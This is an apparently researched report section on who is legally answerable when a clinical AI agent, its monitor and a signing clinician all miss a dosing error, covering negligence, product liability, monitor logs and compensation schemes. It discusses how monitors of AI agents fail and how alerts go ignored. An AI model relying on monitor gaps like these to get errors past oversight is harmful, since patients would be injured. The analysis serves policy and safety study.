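Physicians found treatment errors in about two-thirds of the visits that clinicians left in red and in about a third of those that ended in green, so the colour was an imperfect guide. For tests, the colour was unrelated to whether physicians found an error. If Penda had penalised a clinician for leaving test alerts in red, the clinician would have had a strong defence, but only with access to this table and to figures for the version of the software that flagged them.

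## Who is answerable when every layer misses an error?

Suppose the patient in the potassium case takes the full 400 mEq, has a cardiac arrest and survives with brain damage. The agent proposed the dose, the monitor passed it and the clinician signed it. The family wants somebody to explain what happened, and somebody has to pay for years of care. The National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025) puts average compensation in England at £11.2 million for settled maternity claims involving cerebral palsy or brain damage, though an older patient would usually receive less.

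The family could sue the clinician, the hospital, the agent's developer, the monitor's developer, or all four. As of early October 2026, no court appears to have decided a case about a failure to monitor clinical AI, so lawyers must reason from older rules. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, including some outside health care. The claims generally concerned software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software in treatment decisions, or malfunctioning software.

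Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In the US, patients have sued health systems over software that listens to consultations. But the April 2026 suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare that EisnerAmper describes is about recording patients without consent, so a ruling on it would offer little guidance on monitoring.

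### The clinician who signed

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases English courts use to judge whether care fell below that standard. Under Bolam (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, and Bolitho (1997) requires that opinion to have a logical basis.

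Using AI does not lower the standard expected of clinicians. US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026). In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm from AI in July 2026. The statement is not law, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the group's earlier ones. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Bolam test, which compares a professional's conduct with practice accepted by a responsible body of peers, remains central, and that professionals who don't understand an AI tool or don't oversee its outputs risk being found negligent.

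The clinician who signed for 400 mEq would probably lose a negligence case. The hospital's own instruction gave a dose of 40 mEq, and no responsible body of doctors would defend ten times that. Relying on the monitor is a weak excuse. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* reports that judges have held doctors liable for following wrong guidelines or faulty diagnostic software, because they expect doctors to verify critical information themselves. A court might have some sympathy for a clinician with forty orders waiting, since reasonable care depends partly on the situation, but that workload doesn't make a tenfold overdose reasonable.

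The claim is much weaker in the spironolactone case, where the only sign of danger was a scanned letter about an antibiotic. If the monitor had passed that order, the clinician could argue that most competent colleagues would have signed it too. Clyde & Co expect a claim to fail if the clinician reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong. So a patient is least likely to win against the clinician when the error was hard to see, which is also when a monitor's failure matters most.

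US legislators have mostly confirmed that clinicians are answerable when they use AI. State laws and medical boards increasingly give clinicians final accountability for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations (Shryock, *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, 2026). Texas lets licensed practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment planning but requires them to review the AI-generated records and make the final decision (Avalere Health, *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*). Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). States introduced over 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and 20 states enacted a total of 29 (Manatt Health, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*, 2026). Many states also introduced bills on liability, but the laws they passed in the second quarter dealt mainly with chatbots, disclosure, and the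 use of AI by insurers and providers (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026).

### The hospital that bought, staffed and connected the tools

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the clinicians it employs, and it also has duties of its own. In England, an NHS trust that uses AI diagnostic tools still has a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so Clyde & Co think it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. In the US, a hospital could be negligent if it used an unverified system, failed to install updates, or kept using a system that performed badly.

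The family might find it fairly easy to show that the hospital was careless, for instance because it left clinicians too little time to check orders. Showing that this caused the injury is harder. Suppose rushed clinicians catch 45% of dangerous orders, clinicians with enough time catch 60%, and every missed order injures a patient. Out of 1,000 dangerous orders, rushed clinicians would miss 550 and clinicians with enough time would miss 400. The lack of time therefore accounts for 150 of the 550 injuries, or 27%. But each patient must prove a more than 50% chance that more time would have prevented their own injury. On these figures alone, all 550 claims would fail, including the 150 for injuries that more time would have prevented.

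English courts sometimes accept that a defendant's negligence made a material contribution to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they can't do the same in cases involving AI. This approach may not help here, because the short staffing increased the risk of an overdose without making any particular overdose worse.

The family's case is stronger if the hospital's mistake disabled a check altogether. Suppose the IT team had connected the monitor only to the agent's final message. An expert witness could cite Ghafouri's finding that judges needed the full record to catch such errors, and argue that a properly connected monitor would have flagged the dose.

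### The agent's developer

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. An agent that orders ten times the written dose looks defective. In the US, the patient could also argue that the developer failed to warn hospitals about a known weakness.

The developer will reply that it sold a drafting tool and told the hospital to have a clinician check every order. A contract can support that defence. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, in which the licence for heart-disease prevention software left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

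It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, and Clyde & Co think it might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission plans to consult later this year on changing the definition. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes US federal and state proposals that would apply traditional product liability to AI. If the agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company is even harder to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of such models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee.

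EU law is about to become clearer and more favourable to patients. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products. If an agent goes on sale in November 2026 and injures a patient in 2028, the patient may therefore have to rely on the old rules, unless a court treats a later update as a new product.

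Several of the new rules would help the family:

- Software is a product, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out.
- If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the family shows they are likely.
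- The developer remains responsible for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- The developer cannot pay less because somebody else, such as the clinician, was also at fault. Nor can it use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use for a tenfold dosing error, because any tester could have looked for one.

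### The monitor's developer

Under the directive, when a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court deciding whether it was defective must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This clause seems to fit monitors closely, and it was not in the old list of circumstances that courts had to consider.

One miss doesn't prove that the monitor was defective, though. If the developer had disclosed that the monitor catches 93% of tenfold errors, it could argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. The family might answer that most of Ghafouri's judges caught every overdose, so a monitor that missed several performed worse than the technology allowed. That comparison would help the family, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

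The harder question is again causation. The monitor ordered nothing, so the family has to show that a warning would have stopped the dose. If staff at this hospital open only half of their alerts, and don't act on every alert they open, a warning would probably have changed nothing. The hospital's bad habits would then protect the monitor's developer. (The hospital could not defend itself the same way, because Bolitho prevents a defendant from escaping liability by saying that it would have been negligent again later.)

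EU law would improve the family's position. If the family establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The developer would then have to produce the evidence that staff ignored alerts, and would need the hospital's records to do so.

### Five kinds of responsibility

A court decides only who is legally liable. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates legal liability from four other kinds of responsibility. The last column applies the paper's list to the potassium case.

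| Kind | What it involves | Who mainly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Competence, checking and documentation | The clinician |
| Ethical | Openness with patients and colleagues about the part AI played | The clinician and the hospital's leaders |
| Organisational | Choosing, configuring, staffing and supervising the tools | The hospital's managers |
| Regulatory | Complying with device and AI law | The developers and, for some duties, the hospital |
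| Legal | Liability for harm under the law of the place | Any defendant the court finds liable |

One event can have very different consequences for each of these people. In England, the NHS body would pay a proven claim, and the doctor might also have to answer to the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors. The council has already received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI, according to the opinion article that Sánchez cites. The manager who connected the monitor badly might face no inquiry, and paying the family would not make the next patient safer.

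### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when no one who could have prevented a harm has to answer for it. The potassium case may not have such a gap, because the clinician could have refused the order. The spironolactone case is much closer to having one. The clinician had little chance of finding the letter. The developers and the hospital could have improved the search, but they may avoid liability if the patient can't prove that the search caused the harm. The gap may widen as agents act with less human involvement. The patient can't sue a machine, so *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* considers the manufacturer, the developer, the hospital and whoever maintains the system as possible defendants.

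Xu and colleagues describe a "responsibility paradox", in which clinicians keep formal authority over decisions shaped by systems they did not design and cannot fully inspect. In their critique of the clinician in the loop, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians end up absorbing liability for other people's products. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors and so has a financial interest in the question, argues that doctors should not automatically absorb liability for tools that others developed or supplied, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

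Clinicians can't reliably protect themselves by being cautious. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The surgeons' white paper cites a survey in which members of the public judged doctors no less liable when they rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Staff in less wealthy systems have similar worries. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 professionals, who wanted clear accountability and were particularly concerned about AI advice on dosing.

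The counter-argument is that patients are safer when one identifiable person has to answer for their care. If four organisations share responsibility for a dose, each can assume another has checked it and blame another afterwards. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) add a moral argument in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that because an AI system can't understand a patient's suffering or take responsibility for a decision, delegating the decision to it leaves the patient with nobody to trust. They would keep the clinician responsible, but only if the clinician has real authority over the system, can trace and explain its outputs, and is not forced to automate.

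This is a good argument for having one person who answers to the patient, but a weaker one for making that person pay. A clinician can explain what happened, apologise and face questions about their own conduct while the hospital or an insurer covers the loss. The NHS already works roughly like this. Separating the two roles would also make it easier for doctors to be honest, since admitting they had signed without reading would not leave them with a large bill.

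### What the monitor changes in a lawsuit

The monitor's log is likely to be one of the most important documents in the case. If it shows that the monitor passed the 400 mEq order, it helps the clinician somewhat and hurts the developer. If it shows a warning that the clinician dismissed, the clinician looks reckless. But a clinician in the hypothetical hospital may have dismissed 17 false alarms for every real one. The court also needs the monitor's false-alarm rate, because seeing only the alert about the fatal order would be misleading.

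The log may be just as damaging to managers. If it shows that staff left half of their alerts unopened for six months, the hospital could hardly claim to be surprised by a missed error. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use, why clinicians followed or overrode it, and what thresholds they set for drift. These records help a hospital that acts on them. But if a hospital promised to investigate after three missed test errors and then ignored five, its records would give the family strong evidence against it.

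Keeping fewer records is also risky for a hospital. Berz argues that English courts can draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. Developers often hold the logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. A hospital should therefore secure access to them in its contract with the developer before anyone is hurt.

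Buying a monitor may also raise the standard of care. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who could face criticism for not using an AI system that is good at finding tumours. If most hospitals come to check potassium orders automatically, one that doesn't will need a logical reason. Berz thinks clinicians have a duty to use such a tool only when their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge when to rely on it. Good statistics alone don't create that duty. On that view, a hospital that buys a monitor, explains it and tells staff to use it has raised the standard for its own clinicians first, and one who switches it off to save time will find that hard to defend.

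The contract between the hospital and the vendor can also determine who bears the loss. Suppose a court awards the family $5 million and the hospital pays, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $200,000. The hospital bears the other $4.8 million even if the monitor's failure caused all of the harm. The EU rule against excluding liability protects the patient but leaves hospitals and vendors free to divide the cost between themselves. NHS Resolution warns that hospitals that agree to carry the risk could take on additional liability, and urges them to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover. Some contracts now set higher caps for clinical tools than for administrative ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. A monitor should have the higher cap even if the vendor sells it as a reporting tool.

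If one vendor supplies both the agent and its monitor, the family doesn't have to work out which product failed and can't get caught between two companies blaming each other. But separate companies would each have a reason to expose faults in the other's product. The family loses that help with a single vendor, which also controls both sets of logs. The hospital may also find that one liability cap covers both products.

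A hospital that builds its own monitor could face the same liability claims as a vendor. The EU directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also requires that they do so in the course of a commercial activity. A public hospital might dispute that it meets this requirement, but a private one would have a weaker argument.

### Who should pay, and who should act

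Some proposals for closing the gap prevent harm, some compensate for it, and some do both. The simplest is to name an owner for each layer, as in the register entry that made the chief pharmacist responsible for the potassium monitor. This costs little and gives the family someone to question, but it doesn't compensate them. If the owner lacks the staff or authority to fix a problem, naming them only gives people someone to blame.

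Enterprise liability would make the hospital pay for injuries from its AI-assisted care, whichever person or product made the mistake, and leave it to recover what it can from vendors. The main argument for it is that it gives the hospital a financial reason to prevent injuries. Suppose another pharmacist would cost $150,000 a year and prevent one $1 million injury every four years, saving an average of $250,000 a year. A hospital that pays for injuries would gain by hiring the pharmacist, but if the clinician's insurer pays, the hospital saves $150,000 a year by not hiring. The NHS partly works this way, since its organisations pay proven claims, but patients must still prove negligence. The main objection is that a 25-bed hospital could not survive one large award without insurance, and may have too little bargaining power to recover much from a vendor.

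Insurers could act sooner than legislators. An insurer might require monthly tests with planted errors, separate owners for the agent and its monitor, and access to the vendor's logs as conditions of cover. Mello and Guha recommend matching the monitoring of each tool to its liability risk, and an insurer with claims from hundreds of hospitals is well placed to judge that risk. Many policies are not yet suited to this. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. Strict conditions could also harm patients, because an insurer could refuse to pay if the hospital had skipped its tests. Requiring the insurer to pay the patient first and then seek the money from the hospital would avoid that.

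Under no-fault compensation, the family would have to show that the treatment caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. All 550 patients in the staffing example could then receive compensation, whereas under negligence law it's possible that none would. Compensation could also come sooner. The BMA's *NHS clinical negligence reform* says claims in the current adversarial system can take years or even decades. For claims of £25,000 or less, legal costs in England were 3.7 times the compensation in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office, so a £20,000 payment would come with about £74,000 in legal costs. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when patients can't recover from any liable company.

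The total bill could still rise, because more patients would qualify. Hospitals would also have less reason to improve if they paid the same contribution regardless of their injury record. Charging more to hospitals and vendors with more injuries would restore some of that incentive, though small hospitals have too few injuries for their rates to be a reliable measure of safety.

Mandatory incident reporting would help prevent errors, though reporting alone would not pay for the family's care. Hospitals would have to report near misses as well as injuries, and state whether a monitor had passed the order. Staff will report more if lawyers can't use the report itself as evidence, but the family should still be able to obtain the underlying logs.

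Enterprise liability combined with mandatory reporting looks like the best starting point. The hospital has more power than anyone else to staff, connect and switch off the tools, and through reporting, outside bodies would learn about faults that no single hospital can see. Liability would also give the hospital a financial reason to support named owners. Naming owners under today's liability rules would be the worst combination for staff, because it would give lawyers a list of individuals without giving those individuals any more time.

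The table lists one party for each duty in the potassium case. Testing means planting errors, watching means reviewing logs and results, and stopping means suspending the agent or its monitor. Where a remedy leaves a duty unchanged, the table lists the party most likely to hold it now. For compensation, that is assumed to be a US clinician with their own insurance.

| Duty | Named owner for each layer | Enterprise liability | Insurance conditions | No-fault compensation | Mandatory incident reporting |
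|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Chief pharmacist | Hospital | Insurer's assessor | Hospital | Hospital |
| Watch | Data scientist | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Regulator |
| Stop | On-call pharmacist | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Report | Medical director | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Compensate | Clinician | Hospital | Insurer | Compensation fund | Clinician |
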